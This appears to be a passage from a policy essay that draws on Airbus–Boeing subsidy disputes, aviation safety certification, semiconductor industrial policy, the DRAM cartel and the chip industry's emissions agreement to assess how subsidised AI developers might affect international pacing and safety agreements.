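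These figures come from a calibrated model, not from observed profits. Another commentator, Richard Harris, criticises the model's assumption that Boeing had no subsidies, given Boeing's defence contracts. If the estimate is even roughly right, Airbus cost Boeing about five-sixths of its profit on the 767. Boeing therefore had a strong reason to press Washington to act against European subsidies.

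In *Airbus versus Boeing Revisited*, Irwin and Pavcnik (2001) used actual prices and sales of wide-body jets from 1969 to 1998. Without accounting for how costs fall with experience, they estimate that makers' average margin over cost fell from 36% of the price in the early 1970s to 15% in the late 1990s. As Lockheed and McDonnell Douglas left the market, Airbus and Boeing, which were closely matched and had full ranges of aircraft, competed harder than the larger group had. This supports the claim that a small gap between rivals intensifies a race. It also means that the number of competitors is a poor measure of the pressure on each.

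### Agreements to limit subsidies

The US and European governments first agreed to limit their support in 1992. Direct subsidies could cover at most 33% of an aircraft's development cost, and governments could no longer subsidise production. Airbus had to repay loans as it sold aircraft, and both sides had to report their terms.

Irwin and Pavcnik find that Boeing's and Airbus's aircraft prices both rose by about 3.7% after the agreement. They would expect a rise of that size if the agreement had raised the makers' costs by 5%, but they can't rule out other causes. If the agreement was responsible, airlines paid more because governments limited subsidies, much as an AI developer's customers might pay more if it slowed down.

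The agreement lasted twelve years, until the United States withdrew in October 2004 and took Europe to the WTO. Airbus had overtaken Boeing in deliveries the year before, and Boeing argued that the market leader no longer needed launch aid. Europe filed its own case over American support for Boeing, including research contracts and state tax breaks. The United States was no longer willing to accept a limit it had agreed to when Airbus was behind. Pacing agreements could face the same problem, since every party wants something different from the deal once a follower catches up.

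The dispute became the longest in the WTO's history, and each side won part of its case. The two governments then put tariffs on $11.5 billion of trade, including wine, cheese and tobacco, according to Euronews (2026). Most of the producers harmed by the tariffs had nothing to do with aircraft. Only two parties were involved in the dispute, so even the smallest possible group can fail for seventeen years to keep an agreement.

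In June 2021, the US and the EU suspended their aircraft tariffs for five years. They promised to lend to their makers only on market terms and, according to EUbusiness, to avoid research funding and special tax breaks that would harm the other side. They also agreed to act together against China's support for its own aircraft industry. *Statement by President Joseph R. Biden, Jr* (Biden, 2021) presented this as a significant part of the deal. The prospect of a third subsidised maker gave both sides a reason to settle. This runs against the claim that an extra party makes agreement harder, although China was the target of this agreement and not a party to it.

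When the five years ended in July 2026, the European Commission extended its suspension of tariffs from 11 July because the United States had not brought back its own, according to MLex's *EU Commission prolongs pause on tariffs in Airbus-Boeing dispute* (2026). But on 29 June, four days after the EU backed the extension, the European Investment Bank announced its largest ever corporate loan, €3 billion for research and development at Airbus. The Standard's *Boeing asks US to intervene over record EU loan to Airbus* reports that Boeing asked Washington to obtain a full account of the terms.

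*The U.S. and EU could break their tariff truce* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, still had no details of the Airbus loan in late October and warned that it could violate the 2021 deal. *US official warns EU Airbus loan puts trade deal at risk* (Naharnet, 2026) quotes an EU spokesperson's reply that Brussels remained fully committed to the deal. Whether the loan violates the deal depends mainly on its terms, which the Americans haven't seen. If two allied governments can't easily check the terms of a single loan, they would find it much harder to check a secret training run.

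### How safety rules survived the competition

Coordination on safety went much better over the same period. Before an airline can carry passengers on a new type of aircraft, a government regulator has to approve the design, a process called type certification. The maker shows through analysis, ground tests and flight tests that the design meets published rules, and the regulator can order changes or refuse approval.

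Airbus entered an industry that already had these rules. French and German authorities certified the A300 in March 1974, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did so in May. Airbus needed the American certificate to sell to American airlines, so its government backers had good reason to pay for an aircraft that met American rules.

The International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, sets minimum standards that its 193 member countries apply through their own laws. The FAA and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) rely on much of each other's work under an agreement in force since 2011. When one has certified an aircraft, the other concentrates on new or unusual features instead of repeating every test. This saves aircraft makers money and gives both regulators a reason to keep their rules similar.

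Flying became far safer as Airbus grew. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that a passenger's risk of dying fell from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–22. A subsidised entrant can therefore become the largest maker in an industry without stopping safety from improving. Competition may not have contributed to the improvement, much of which came from better engines, navigation and training.

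### The 737 MAX

The main counter-example began in December 2010, when Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its single-aisle jet with more efficient engines. The following July, American Airlines, a major Boeing customer, announced an order for 260 Airbus jets. Boeing had been considering an entirely new aircraft but decided instead to put larger engines on the 737, a design from the 1960s.

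The engines changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings caused it to push the nose down repeatedly, and two aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

After an investigation, the Democratic majority on the US House transportation committee reported in September 2020 that competition with the A320neo had put Boeing under great pressure to cut costs, keep to its schedule and avoid extra pilot training. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training, which gave it a reason to play down the aircraft's new features.

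The committee also criticised how the FAA delegated its work. American law lets the agency authorise a maker's employees to check compliance on its behalf. Some of these employees at Boeing knew of problems and did not report them. A panel of regulators from ten jurisdictions had already concluded in 2019 that the FAA did not know enough about MCAS to assess it properly. During development, Boeing had increased how far the software could move the tail surface at one time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees without fully updating the safety documents.

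Mutual recognition then spread the mistake, because other regulators had relied heavily on the FAA's approval. They still acted independently afterwards. China grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash and Europe a day later, both before the FAA did. EASA did its own review before letting the MAX fly again in January 2021.

This is the best evidence in aviation for the claim that closer rivals race more. Launch aid had helped create the original A320, and without that aid Boeing might have had more time to design a new aircraft. But a similar failure happened before Airbus had delivered any aircraft. McDonnell Douglas was competing with Lockheed when a cargo door blew off a DC-10 in 1972, and the FAA accepted a voluntary fix instead of ordering one. Two years later, a door failed on another DC-10 near Paris and 346 people died. In both cases, competition put pressure on safety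 and the regulator trusted the maker too much.

### China's C919

COMAC, a Chinese state-owned company founded in 2008, makes the C919, which competes with the Airbus A320 and the Boeing 737. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, estimated in 2020 that COMAC had received $49–72 billion in state-related support. China certified the C919 in 2022, and it entered domestic service the next year.

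COMAC also wants European approval for its C919 jet. EASA's director estimated in April 2025 that certification would take three to six years. Chen reported in July that EASA's flight tests were nearly complete but that sources couldn't say when certification would follow (*EU test pilots find ‘no major hardware risks’ with China’s C919 jet*, 2026). In November, Wu still described certification as a process that would take several years (*Beyond Western Validation*, 2026).

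Airlines are one reason COMAC keeps seeking Western certification. An executive at Malaysia Airlines' parent company said that certification would improve the C919's opportunities (Chen, 2026, *China's C919 on Malaysia Airlines' radar, but Western certification preferred*). Gulf airlines have kept ordering from Airbus and Boeing. COMAC therefore has a commercial reason to meet foreign safety rules, which counts against the claim that subsidised entrants resist them.

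The rules don't apply everywhere, however. Wu reports that airlines in Indonesia, Laos and Vietnam have carried more than 700,000 passengers on nine of COMAC's smaller C909 jets under regional regulatory arrangements. A large subsidised maker could eventually build a market in which European approval hardly matters.

Certification can also become part of a trade dispute. NBR's *Delayed Airbus deliveries tied to Comac C919 approval* (2026) describes reports that Airbus jets were delivered late in China because Europe was slow to approve the C919. If China delayed the deliveries for that reason, it was using its market to pressure a safety regulator. An AI regulator that had to approve a foreign national champion's model might face similar pressure.

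### Which of these conditions frontier AI has

Aviation's safety rules survived the entry of subsidised aircraft makers because breaking them was expensive for everyone involved. A maker can't sell aircraft without a certificate. A crash is public, brings in official investigators and leads to lawsuits against the airline and often the maker. Airlines also lose passengers and aircraft when a design is unsafe. Only some of these conditions apply to frontier AI.

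| Condition in aviation | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| A binding licence before sale | China requires developers to register public services. The EU imposes duties but doesn't approve each model before release, and the United States has rejected licensing. |
| Visible accidents and official investigators | Some failures are public, such as the break-in at Hugging Face. Others can stay inside a company, and no permanent body investigates them with powers like those of an air accident board. |
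| Liability for harm | Victims can sue, but courts have settled little about when a developer is responsible for what its model or a user does. |
| Customers who demand safety | Businesses want reliable models that protect their data. The victims of a cyberattack usually aren't the attacker's AI supplier's customers. |
| Power to ground a faulty design | Developers can withdraw models from their own servers, but not published weights. |

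Customer pressure is a particularly weak substitute for regulation in AI. Passengers and airlines both want aircraft to land safely, but someone who wants a model for hacking may prefer one with fewer safeguards. Aviation is therefore a better guide to preventing ordinary errors in AI products than to preventing misuse.

Certification was also already a condition of entering the market by the time Airbus had an aircraft to sell, so Airbus was like the late newcomer in the auditing game, which gains by joining. But most governments are subsidising AI developers before agreeing on an equivalent requirement. Mistral could release Large 4, and its American rivals could release their models, without first getting a certificate from any regulator.

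## Subsidised chip makers: entry, price-fixing and a shared emissions limit

Airbus is the only subsidised newcomer to have become a leading maker of large airliners, and it had to meet existing safety rules before it could sell anything. Chip making had more newcomers, and they needed no equivalent of a safety certificate. Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and China each subsidised companies trying to catch up with American leaders, with mixed results. Chip designs also go out of date within a few years, so chip making resembles frontier AI more closely than aircraft making does.

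### Japan's rise and the 1986 agreement

From the 1950s, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) decided which companies could license foreign chip technology. It forced changes in favour of the Japanese side in 40% of the cases companies submitted, according to *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2026). From 1976 to 1980, MITI also ran the very large-scale integration (VLSI) project with Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi, NEC and Toshiba. The state supplied about 40% of the roughly ¥70 billion budget as loans for the companies to repay out of profits, like launch aid for Airbus.

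By the mid-1980s, Japanese companies sold most of the world's DRAM, the working memory of computers. Intel had left the market, and Texas Instruments and Micron were the only large American sellers remaining. The VLSI project was one of several causes. Japanese makers could also borrow cheaply from banks in their own corporate groups and sell to a large domestic electronics industry. Their chips were more reliable too. Hewlett-Packard, an American buyer, reported in 1980 that they failed far less often than American ones.

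The United States and Japan enforced a limit on Japan's subsidised chip industry, but it took six years. In a 1986 trade agreement with the United States, Japan promised to stop its companies from selling chips below cost. A side letter set out the expectation that foreign makers would gain 20% of the Japanese market within five years. In April 1987 the US government decided that Japan was not complying and put 100% tariffs on $300 million of Japanese goods. The two governments signed a new agreement in 1991 to replace the first, and the foreign share reached 20% in late 1992.

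Memory prices rose after the agreement, partly because demand for computers was strong. Samsung, a South Korean company outside the agreement, was one of the main beneficiaries. It had lost money on DRAM since entering the market in 1983, but made large profits in the shortage of 1988. Its position was much like that of the oil producers outside OPEC, which sold more while the members limited production.

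### SEMATECH

In 1987, fourteen American chip makers formed SEMATECH, a consortium for research on manufacturing methods. The Defense Department paid just under half of the consortium's annual budget of about $200 million. Only American-owned companies could join, and SEMATECH turned down Hitachi's American subsidiary in 1988. American makers then won back market share from Japan, and SEMATECH received some of the credit.

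Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, compared six of the consortium's members with 65 other American chip companies. They estimate that membership reduced a company's research spending by about 1.4% of its sales. In 1991 the reduction totalled $300 million, or about 9% of all research spending in their sample. They attribute this to members sharing results and no longer paying for the same experiments twice. If so, the members got as much useful research as before for less money, and would have had good reason to form the consortium without a subsidy.

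The National Academies' *SEMATECH Revisited* describes Irwin and Klenow's estimated effect as small and only marginally significant, although seven of the eight main estimates are more than twice their standard errors. Irwin and Klenow concede that their productivity results are uninformative. The subsidy may have contributed very little to the American recovery, which they also attribute to a cheaper dollar, the 1986 agreement, and a shift in demand from memory chips to microprocessors.

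SEMATECH is still a useful comparison for AI because public money supported competing chip makers and they spent less. A government that pays existing rivals to do research together may save them money without adding a competitor. But the savings don't slow development, and companies can use them to speed it up.

### South Korea and Taiwan

Subsidies had a stronger effect in South Korea and Taiwan, which started much further behind. Goldberg and colleagues report that the South Korean government paid for most of the country's chip research through the 1980s. It also protected the home market and set up a public institute that worked with Samsung, Goldstar (now LG) and Hyundai, but the companies took on much of the risk of building factories.

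Taiwan had no companies of that size, so the government built a pilot plant with technology from the American company RCA and then turned parts of the project into businesses. One of them was TSMC, founded in 1987 to make chips that other companies had designed. Because of manufacturers like TSMC, chip designers no longer need their own factories, and about 90% of chip companies don't have one. A subsidy for one manufacturer made it easier for hundreds of designers to enter the industry. Publicly funded data centres that rent computing to anyone could make entry easier for AI developers too, even if the data centres' owners never train a frontier model.

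State support wasn't enough by itself in either country. Samsung, Goldstar and Hyundai made 22 technology agreements, mostly with American companies, between 1983 and 1985. Goldberg and colleagues found no country outside the United States that had built a chip industry without substantial foreign technology. American companies were willing to sell it, partly because these countries were Cold War allies. Japanese companies shared much less with South Korean ones because they expected to compete with them. Anthropic limits the use of its best models to build rival ones for the same reason.

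### China's funds

China has supported chip making since the 1960s and spent far more after 2014, when it set up a national investment fund. The fund's three rounds, in 2014, 2019 and 2024, raised about 690 billion yuan, or roughly $95 billion. Goldberg and colleagues find that China's support is not unusually large once they account for the size of its market.

They nevertheless conclude that China has not reached the frontier in any part of the chip supply chain, and mainly blame poor access to foreign technology. Until the 2010s, China bought too few chips for its own use to demand technology in exchange for access to its market. By the time it had that bargaining power, the United States was restricting exports. Their conclusion about the frontier relies on data that are several years old. In late 2022, China's Yangtze Memory was selling flash memory (which stores data when the power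 is off) about as advanced as its rivals'. By 2025, the Chinese company CXMT was the fourth-largest maker of DRAM, with about 4% of world sales.

China's record with chip makers suggests that governments can't count on money alone to produce a frontier AI developer, although catching up may be easier in AI. Chinese AI developers have come within a few months of the frontier despite the same export controls, probably because published research and a model's outputs are easier to learn from than a chip factory.

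### More entrants, then fewer survivors

After four decades of subsidies, the world has few memory makers. The table shows what became of nine companies that were making DRAM in 1998 and later admitted to fixing its price. It leaves out others, such as LG, whose chip business Hyundai took over in 1999.

| Year | Makers left | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 9 | Samsung, Hyundai, Micron, Siemens, NEC, Hitachi, Mitsubishi, Toshiba and Nanya all made DRAM |
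| 2001 | 8 | NEC and Hitachi had combined their DRAM businesses as Elpida |
| 2003 | 6 | Toshiba had left the market and Mitsubishi had handed its business to Elpida |
| 2009 | 5 | Qimonda, which had taken over the former Siemens business, went bankrupt |
| 2013 | 4 | Micron bought Elpida, which had also gone bankrupt |

Hyundai's business is now SK Hynix. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of the world's DRAM, and Taiwan's Nanya is a small producer. The same three large firms supply essentially all the high-bandwidth memory for AI chips. Akimitsu gives that market a concentration index of 4,174, equivalent to a market of 2.4 equal-sized firms.

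Experience is one reason for the decline. Goldberg and colleagues estimate a learning rate of about 22%, which usually means that unit costs fall by 22% each time a maker's total past output doubles. Three doublings cut the cost of a chip by more than half. The company that sells the most therefore lowers its costs fastest, and smaller rivals lose money whenever prices fall. Leading AI developers may gain a similar advantage if their own models speed up their research.

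Subsidies still affected which companies survived. Hynix nearly collapsed in 2001, and creditors, including state-owned banks, rescued it. Its board rejected a sale of the memory business to Micron in April 2002. The United States and the EU treated the rescue as an illegal subsidy and imposed duties of about 44% and 35% on its chips. Without the rescue, there would probably be two large DRAM makers today instead of three. A subsidy that prevents a bankruptcy can therefore affect the number of competitors for longer than one that pays for entry.

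### The memory-chip cartel

Latecomers to the memory chip market joined a price-fixing agreement. The European Commission's *Antitrust* (2010) dates the DRAM cartel from 1 July 1998 to 15 June 2002 and names ten members. Because Elpida was a joint venture of NEC and Hitachi, these amounted to eight or nine separate sellers at any one time. The members came from the United States, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Germany, and included Samsung, Hynix and Nanya, none of which had made DRAM before the 1980s.

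The members mostly dealt with one another in pairs. They agreed on the prices they would quote to large computer makers, such as Dell and Apple, and exchanged sales figures to check that the others kept to those prices, according to the US Department of Justice's *Three Samsung Executives Agree to Plead Guilty, Serve Jail Time* (2006). No trade association ran the arrangement, and it needed a lot of contact because eight sellers make 28 possible pairs.

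The cartel lasted almost four years, near the bottom of the range of average cartel lifespans that Levenstein and Suslow found. It ended because Micron reported it. American law gives full amnesty to the first cartel member to confess, and Cleary Gottlieb's *Commission Issues Its First Cartel Settlement Decision In The DRAM Case* (2010) recounts that Micron's application led to the first subpoenas in June 2002. A Micron sales manager later admitted altering and withholding documents.

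| Company | EU fine | US fine |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung | €145.7 million | $300 million |
| Infineon (formerly part of Siemens) | €56.7 million | $160 million |
| Hynix | €51.5 million | $185 million |
| Elpida, NEC and Hitachi | €41.3 million | $84 million (Elpida) |
| Toshiba | €17.6 million | – |
| Mitsubishi | €16.6 million | – |
| Nanya | €1.8 million | – |
| Micron | None | None |

Several executives from Infineon, Hynix and Samsung also agreed to jail terms of four to eight months.

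The cartel weakens the claim that subsidised entrants naturally stay outside agreements. But its members wanted higher prices, and each profited directly from joining. The restraint was also not very strong. DRAM prices collapsed in 2001 while the cartel was still operating, and its members never agreed to stop developing better chips, whereas AI developers in a pacing agreement would have to limit the research itself.

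A safety agreement could encourage confessions like Micron's by offering a reduced penalty to the first member that reports a breach in which it took part. This would make it riskier for two or more developers to cheat together in secret. But amnesty under antitrust law would threaten a pacing agreement that broke that law, because any member could escape punishment by reporting the others.

### The emissions agreement

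While they were secretly fixing prices, many of the same companies belonged to associations that were openly cutting pollution together. Chip makers etch circuits and clean equipment with perfluorocompounds (PFCs), a group of very powerful greenhouse gases that includes perfluorocarbons. One of them, tetrafluoromethane, stays in the air for about 50,000 years and over a century traps 7,390 times as much heat as the same weight of carbon dioxide, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Basic Information*.

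The agreement came from the World Semiconductor Council, a group of industry associations from the main chip-making regions. Japan's electronics association, JEITA (2026), says the American and Japanese industries decided to set it up after their governments' chip agreement ended in August 1996. In April 1999 the associations of the United States, Japan, Europe, South Korea and Taiwan promised to cut PFC emissions to at least 10% below their 1995 level by the end of 2010. Council members made more than 90% of the world's chips, according to the EPA's *International Activities*.

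The target was harder than it sounds because the industry was growing so fast. A chart by Fraust (2002) shows emissions growing by 16% a year if companies did nothing. At that rate, they would have reached about nine times the 1995 level by 2010, so meeting the target meant avoiding roughly 90% of the emissions expected that year.

| Period | Associations | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999–2010 | 5 | Total emissions at least 10% below the baseline | 32% below |
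| 2011–2020 | 6, including China | Emissions per area of silicon wafer 30% lower | 22.9% lower |
| 2022–2030 | 6, including China | A "reduction rate" of 85%, up from 82.6% | – |

South Korean and Taiwanese makers got easier terms because they had used very little of these gases in 1995. The others let South Korea use 1997 as its baseline and Taiwan use an average of 1997 and 1999. China joined the Council in 2006 and took part in the second round, which dropped the limit on total emissions. The World Semiconductor Council (2018) reported that by 2017 emissions per area were 21.6% lower than in 2010 but total emissions were 3.9% higher, which implies that the industry was processing about a third more silicon.

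In the second round, the group grew, weakened its target and then missed it. This is consistent with the premise that more parties make restraint harder, but other causes are at least as likely. The companies had already made the easiest cuts, and the Council blamed more complex manufacturing and new gases. Electronic Specifier's *European fluorinated greenhouse gas emissions cut by 42%* (2021) reports that European makers cut their total emissions by 42% over the same decade, so the second round's weaker terms did not stop one region from doing more.

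### Who checked

The companies measured their own emissions using common methods, and the Council published one combined figure each year. Fraust notes that the goal applied to associations, not individual companies. A company could therefore do nothing and rely on others in its association, and outsiders would not see this in the published figures.

Scientists can check the total by measuring the gases in the atmosphere. Kim, Fraser and colleagues (2014), in *Quantifying aluminum and semiconductor industry perfluorocarbon emissions from atmospheric measurements*, found significantly higher emissions of two perfluorocarbons than countries' and industries' reports implied. Aluminium smelters emit the same gases, so the gap doesn't prove that chip makers under-reported, but it is a good reason to treat the 32% as the industry's own estimate.

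### What compliance cost

JEITA says Japanese makers invested heavily in equipment that destroys the gases and assigned many process engineers to cutting emissions. They cut emissions by 50.6% by 2010, well beyond what the agreement required. I-Connect007 and other trade outlets reported the later shortfall without suggesting that any company had suffered commercially for taking part.

Some of the changes recovered part of their cost. The EPA found that between 10% and 80% of the gas had been passing through the machines unused, and that several of the new methods also made production more efficient. Newer methods of cleaning the equipment could be faster and emit less. Emissions from etching were harder to reduce cheaply.

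Above all, the agreement didn't worsen or delay anyone's chips. A maker that ignored it would have saved some money on equipment but wouldn't have reached the next generation of chips any sooner. The industry resisted limits that might have slowed technical progress. In its latest statement, the World Semiconductor Council (2026) asks governments to exempt related gases that chip makers can't yet replace.

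The Council's work on subsidies is a useful comparison because it involves the same six regions. In 2017 their governments adopted guidelines under which state support should be transparent and not distort trade. They have since reviewed 42 support programmes and begun on 12 more. But they disagree about what counts as support, and in June 2026 the Council noted that the governments had not indicated any plan for a workshop on subsidies that year. Although the number of parties is the same in both cases, sharing information about subsidies is harder because a government could lose its advantage by doing so.

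Rivalry between governments has not ended cooperation on emissions. Nanxiang Chen of Yangtze Memory, which is on a US export blacklist, chaired the World Semiconductor Council (2025) meeting in Qingdao. The American and Chinese industry associations both took part again in 2026.

### AI rules that would cost little speed

The emissions agreement is the best precedent for AI safety standards that developers can meet without falling behind, such as reporting incidents or protecting models from theft. Subsidised developers from several countries could probably agree on these, especially if newcomers got more time to comply. It is a poor precedent for a pacing agreement, which would limit what developers compete on. The 1986 chip agreement is a closer precedent for that, and the United States had to use tariffs to enforce it.

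An agreement covering 90% of chip production was good enough because if a chip maker with 5% of the industry's emissions ignored the target, the others would still achieve most of the benefit. Covering 90% of use might also be good enough for ordinary AI harms, such as errors in widely used products. But a single developer could cause a catastrophe with one model, even if the others were careful. An agreement to prevent that would have to include every developer capable of building such a model and check each one separately, because a combined figure for the industry might not reveal one dangerous developer.

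## Safety conditions, joint projects and public developers

An agreement that has to include every dangerous developer needs a way to bring in reluctant ones. A government already has leverage over a developer it subsidises, because it can attach conditions to its support. In return for computing time or equity investment, it could require the developer to admit auditors, report incidents, protect its models from theft or join a pacing agreement. The effect of a subsidy on coordination may therefore depend on its terms as much as on its size.

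Safety conditions on a subsidy work only if refusing them would cost the developer more than accepting them. Suppose a pacing agreement would cost a mid-tier developer €100 million a year in lost sales. The developer would join to keep subsidised computing time worth €150 million a year, but not if it were worth €60 million. A one-off grant won't keep it in the agreement, since it can leave once it has the money. Audits and incident reports cost much less, so a small subsidy may be enough to secure them.

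### What current programmes ask for

The EU's Frontier AI Grand Challenge has similar terms. The winner gets up to 2.5% of the EU's shared supercomputing capacity for a year and must comply with the AI Act, according to the European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Call for SMEs to Join the Frontier AI Grand Challenge*. The winning group, led by the Italian company Domyn, will build an open-source model in all 24 EU languages, according to the European Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026).

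If EUROPA's model falls under the Act's strictest duties, the condition covers much of what a safety-minded sponsor would want. But the Act applies to anyone who sells such a model in the EU, so the condition adds only the loss of computing time as a penalty. Cineca's *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches “Frontier AI grand challenge”* also lists open weights as a requirement, which could make safety harder because nobody can recall a model once its weights are public.

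Britain's terms are weaker. Sovereign AI, the government's investment programme for AI companies, offers startups up to a million GPU-hours each, about a sixth of what Mistral used to train Large 4. According to Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment*, companies that receive equity investment or computing time "undergo due diligence and are expected to comply with all applicable laws". The programme also has up to £100 million for government contracts, and one of the first four challenges is to find ways to manage the risks of AI agents. A government can buy safety work this way without making it a condition of other support.

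The EU is also choosing companies to build its gigafactories, each with computing power equal to at least 75,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking's *Call for Tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) requires each one to be "a facility of secure and trustworthy AI". It then asks bidders to assure it that data stays under EU law, that EU or national courts have jurisdiction, and that foreign entities can't interfere. Security here means protecting European users from foreign governments more than protecting the public from a dangerous model. These terms bind the data centres' operators. But public authorities will buy a guaranteed share of the computing time, and they could still set safety terms for the developers that use it.

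None of the terms quoted here would require a recipient to join a pacing agreement, but in 2026 there was none to join. A government could still make funding conditional on a promise to join one if the leading developers do. A recipient would give up little by making that promise when it signed, and the government would find it much harder to get the promise later from a developer that had caught up.

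### Why a sponsor may not enforce its own terms

A government that wants a national champion to succeed has a reason not to punish it. In a UK government press release about Sovereign AI's first equity investment, the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, says that "supporting strategic national champions" will help competitive companies start, grow and stay in Britain. If one of those companies broke a safety condition, the government would have to choose between enforcing the condition and helping the company grow, which was the reason for the investment.

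Suppose a government has spent €500 million on a champion, has promised another €200 million, and expects the finished model to be worth €800 million to the country. If the champion skips an audit, cutting it off would save €200 million but lose the €800 million, so the government will do it only if it values the audit at more than €600 million. The champion can work this out too. The economist János Kornai used the term "soft budget constraint" for a similar problem, in which firms expect the state to rescue them whatever they do.

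A threat to penalise a developer is more credible when the penalty is small. A government that supplies computing time month by month can withhold one month's supply without ending the project, whereas it can't easily take back equity. It can also require the audit before the next payment rather than after it. Either approach would be awkward for the Scaleup Europe Fund, because the Commission invests on the same terms as private investors, who may not want safety conditions that reduce their returns.

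Another solution is to have someone other than the sponsor enforce the terms. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes letting countries import advanced chips only if an international agency has certified their regulation of frontier AI. A government that did not hold its national champion to the terms would then risk the chip supply of its whole industry. Belfield points out that many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas each controlled nuclear good has between six and 59 manufacturers.

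The main weakness of Belfield's plan is that it moves the conflict of interest to the country that controls the chips. The United States has champions of its own and could use certification to hold back their competitors. The plan also depends on frontier models continuing to need enormous amounts of computing power, as Belfield acknowledges. A developer that found a method that needed far less could ignore the restriction.

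### Technology in exchange for restraint

The nuclear comparison in Belfield's title refers to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most countries gave up nuclear weapons in exchange for help with civilian nuclear power. Stafford and Trager's preliminary draft *The IAEA Solution* (2022) models a similar bargain for AI.

In their model, two states pursue AI and one is ahead. Each can pay for research, which may produce a discovery but may also cause an accident that harms both. One future discovery, though neither state knows which, will be a breakthrough that ends the race and leaves the loser permanently worse off. Under the bargain, the follower stops its research, and the leader hands over an older discovery whenever it makes a new one, so the gap stays the same. If either breaks the deal, the other stops cooperating for good. The leader is then sure of reaching the breakthrough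 first, the follower gets tested technology for free, and accidents are rarer because only one state is experimenting.

Whether both states will keep the deal depends on the gap between them. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, both will keep it only if the gap is two discoveries.

| Leader's advantage | Follower prefers | Leader prefers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 discovery | Racing | The deal | Race |
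| 2 discoveries | The deal | The deal | Deal |
| 3 or more | The deal | Racing | Race |

A very close follower thinks it can win, while a leader that is far ahead stops sharing because it has little to fear from a race. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. It occurs when ordinary AI advances are valuable enough that even a distant follower would keep racing, but not so valuable that no deal is possible. High stakes make the leader willing to share in exchange for certainty. When Stafford and Trager make losing the race a quarter as bad in this example, the leader won't share at any gap.

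A catch-up subsidy could therefore make a bargain possible or prevent one. In this example, cutting the gap from three discoveries to two would give the leader a reason to negotiate, but cutting it from two to one would make the follower refuse. When ordinary advances are worth little, however, a follower that is far enough behind gives up on its own, and a subsidy might bring it back into the race.

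Cash often works less well than technology. A follower that takes one large payment can keep the money and go on racing. With regular payments, the leader pulls further ahead while the follower does nothing. Suppose the leader would stop paying once it was five discoveries ahead. A follower that is four behind would expect the payments to end soon and would do better to start racing now. The leader knows this, so it has no reason to pay when the gap is three. The same reasoning applies to every smaller gap, so the payments never begin. Sharing technology keeps the gap constant, so the follower can always threaten to race again. Stafford and Trager do find some cases in which only cash works, and others in which a technology deal holds even though the leader can't check whether the follower is doing secret research.

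A European government can't offer this bargain to its own champion, because it has no frontier technology to share. The offer would have to come from the leading American or Chinese developers or their governments. Accepting it would also require the champion to stop pursuing the frontier, which was the purpose of the subsidy. The model has only two states, so it leaves out the risk that offering this bargain to one follower encourages other governments to fund developers until they are close enough to the frontier to be offered it too.

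The NPT's history supports part of the model. By the end of 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that the treaty should forbid the spread of nuclear weapons technology. Countries without the bomb objected that they would get nothing in return, and several could have built one within years. The superpowers then accepted articles that protect civilian nuclear programmes and commit members to exchanging equipment and knowledge. About 40 countries could now build nuclear weapons, and nine have them.

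It is less clear that the assistance caused the restraint. Stafford and Trager cite studies in which countries that received civilian help were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons, though one of these studies also found that NPT members were less likely to start a weapons programme. Security guarantees from nuclear-armed allies also gave many countries less reason to build their own nuclear weapons. Swango (2014), a critic cited by Stafford and Trager, argues that the United States was not committed to helping members when it ratified the treaty. It was also willing to share nuclear technology with some countries that stayed outside. Stafford and Trager reply that the promise of civilian help was still essential to persuading the countries that the treaty would bar from pursuing the bomb.

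The bargain is harder with AI than with nuclear power, partly because a training run leaves less for inspectors to find than uranium enrichment does. Older AI discoveries may also help a follower reach the frontier, much as civilian nuclear knowledge can help a country build a bomb.

### One joint developer instead of several

Governments could also pool their money in one developer. In *Airbus for AI*, Tan, Jackson and colleagues (2025) propose that countries such as Canada, France, Germany and Japan combine their national champions and public laboratories in a Public AI Company. The members would share computing power and the expensive first stage of training, and the company would sell through "one API, not twenty" (an API lets other software use a model). Abecassis and colleagues propose a similar partnership in the Oxford blueprint, partly because separate champions duplicate one another's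 infrastructure.

Pooling may reduce the number of parties to an agreement, depending on how close the national champions already are to the frontier. Suppose a pacing agreement needs six leading developers and anyone else near the frontier, and four national champions merge.

| | Parties before | Parties after | Pairs of parties before | Pairs after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four champions are near the frontier | 10 | 7 | 45 | 21 |
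| None of the four is near the frontier | 6 | 7 | 15 | 21 |

The second row better fits the case for pooling. Abecassis and colleagues favour a partnership because they think national champions will stay behind the frontier. If they are right and the partnership succeeds, it adds a party to frontier coordination, which none of the champions would have become.

The joint developer may also find it hard to enter agreements. If each of four governments has a veto and an independent 90% chance of approving a pacing agreement, the chance that all four approve is about 66%. If three votes are enough, the chance of approval rises to about 95%. A partnership with vetoes could therefore be a less reliable party to an agreement than a national champion backed by one government.

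Tan and colleagues expect political interference and advise starting with "four labs, not twenty". Leicht would keep governments out of technical decisions and have each appoint a senior official to deal with the project. He also worries that the United States could tempt a member away with data centres or an exemption from export controls. To prevent this, he would make members irrevocably commit most of their resources in advance. Otherwise, a member could leave with what it had learned and rebuild its own national champion, and the number of developers would rise again.

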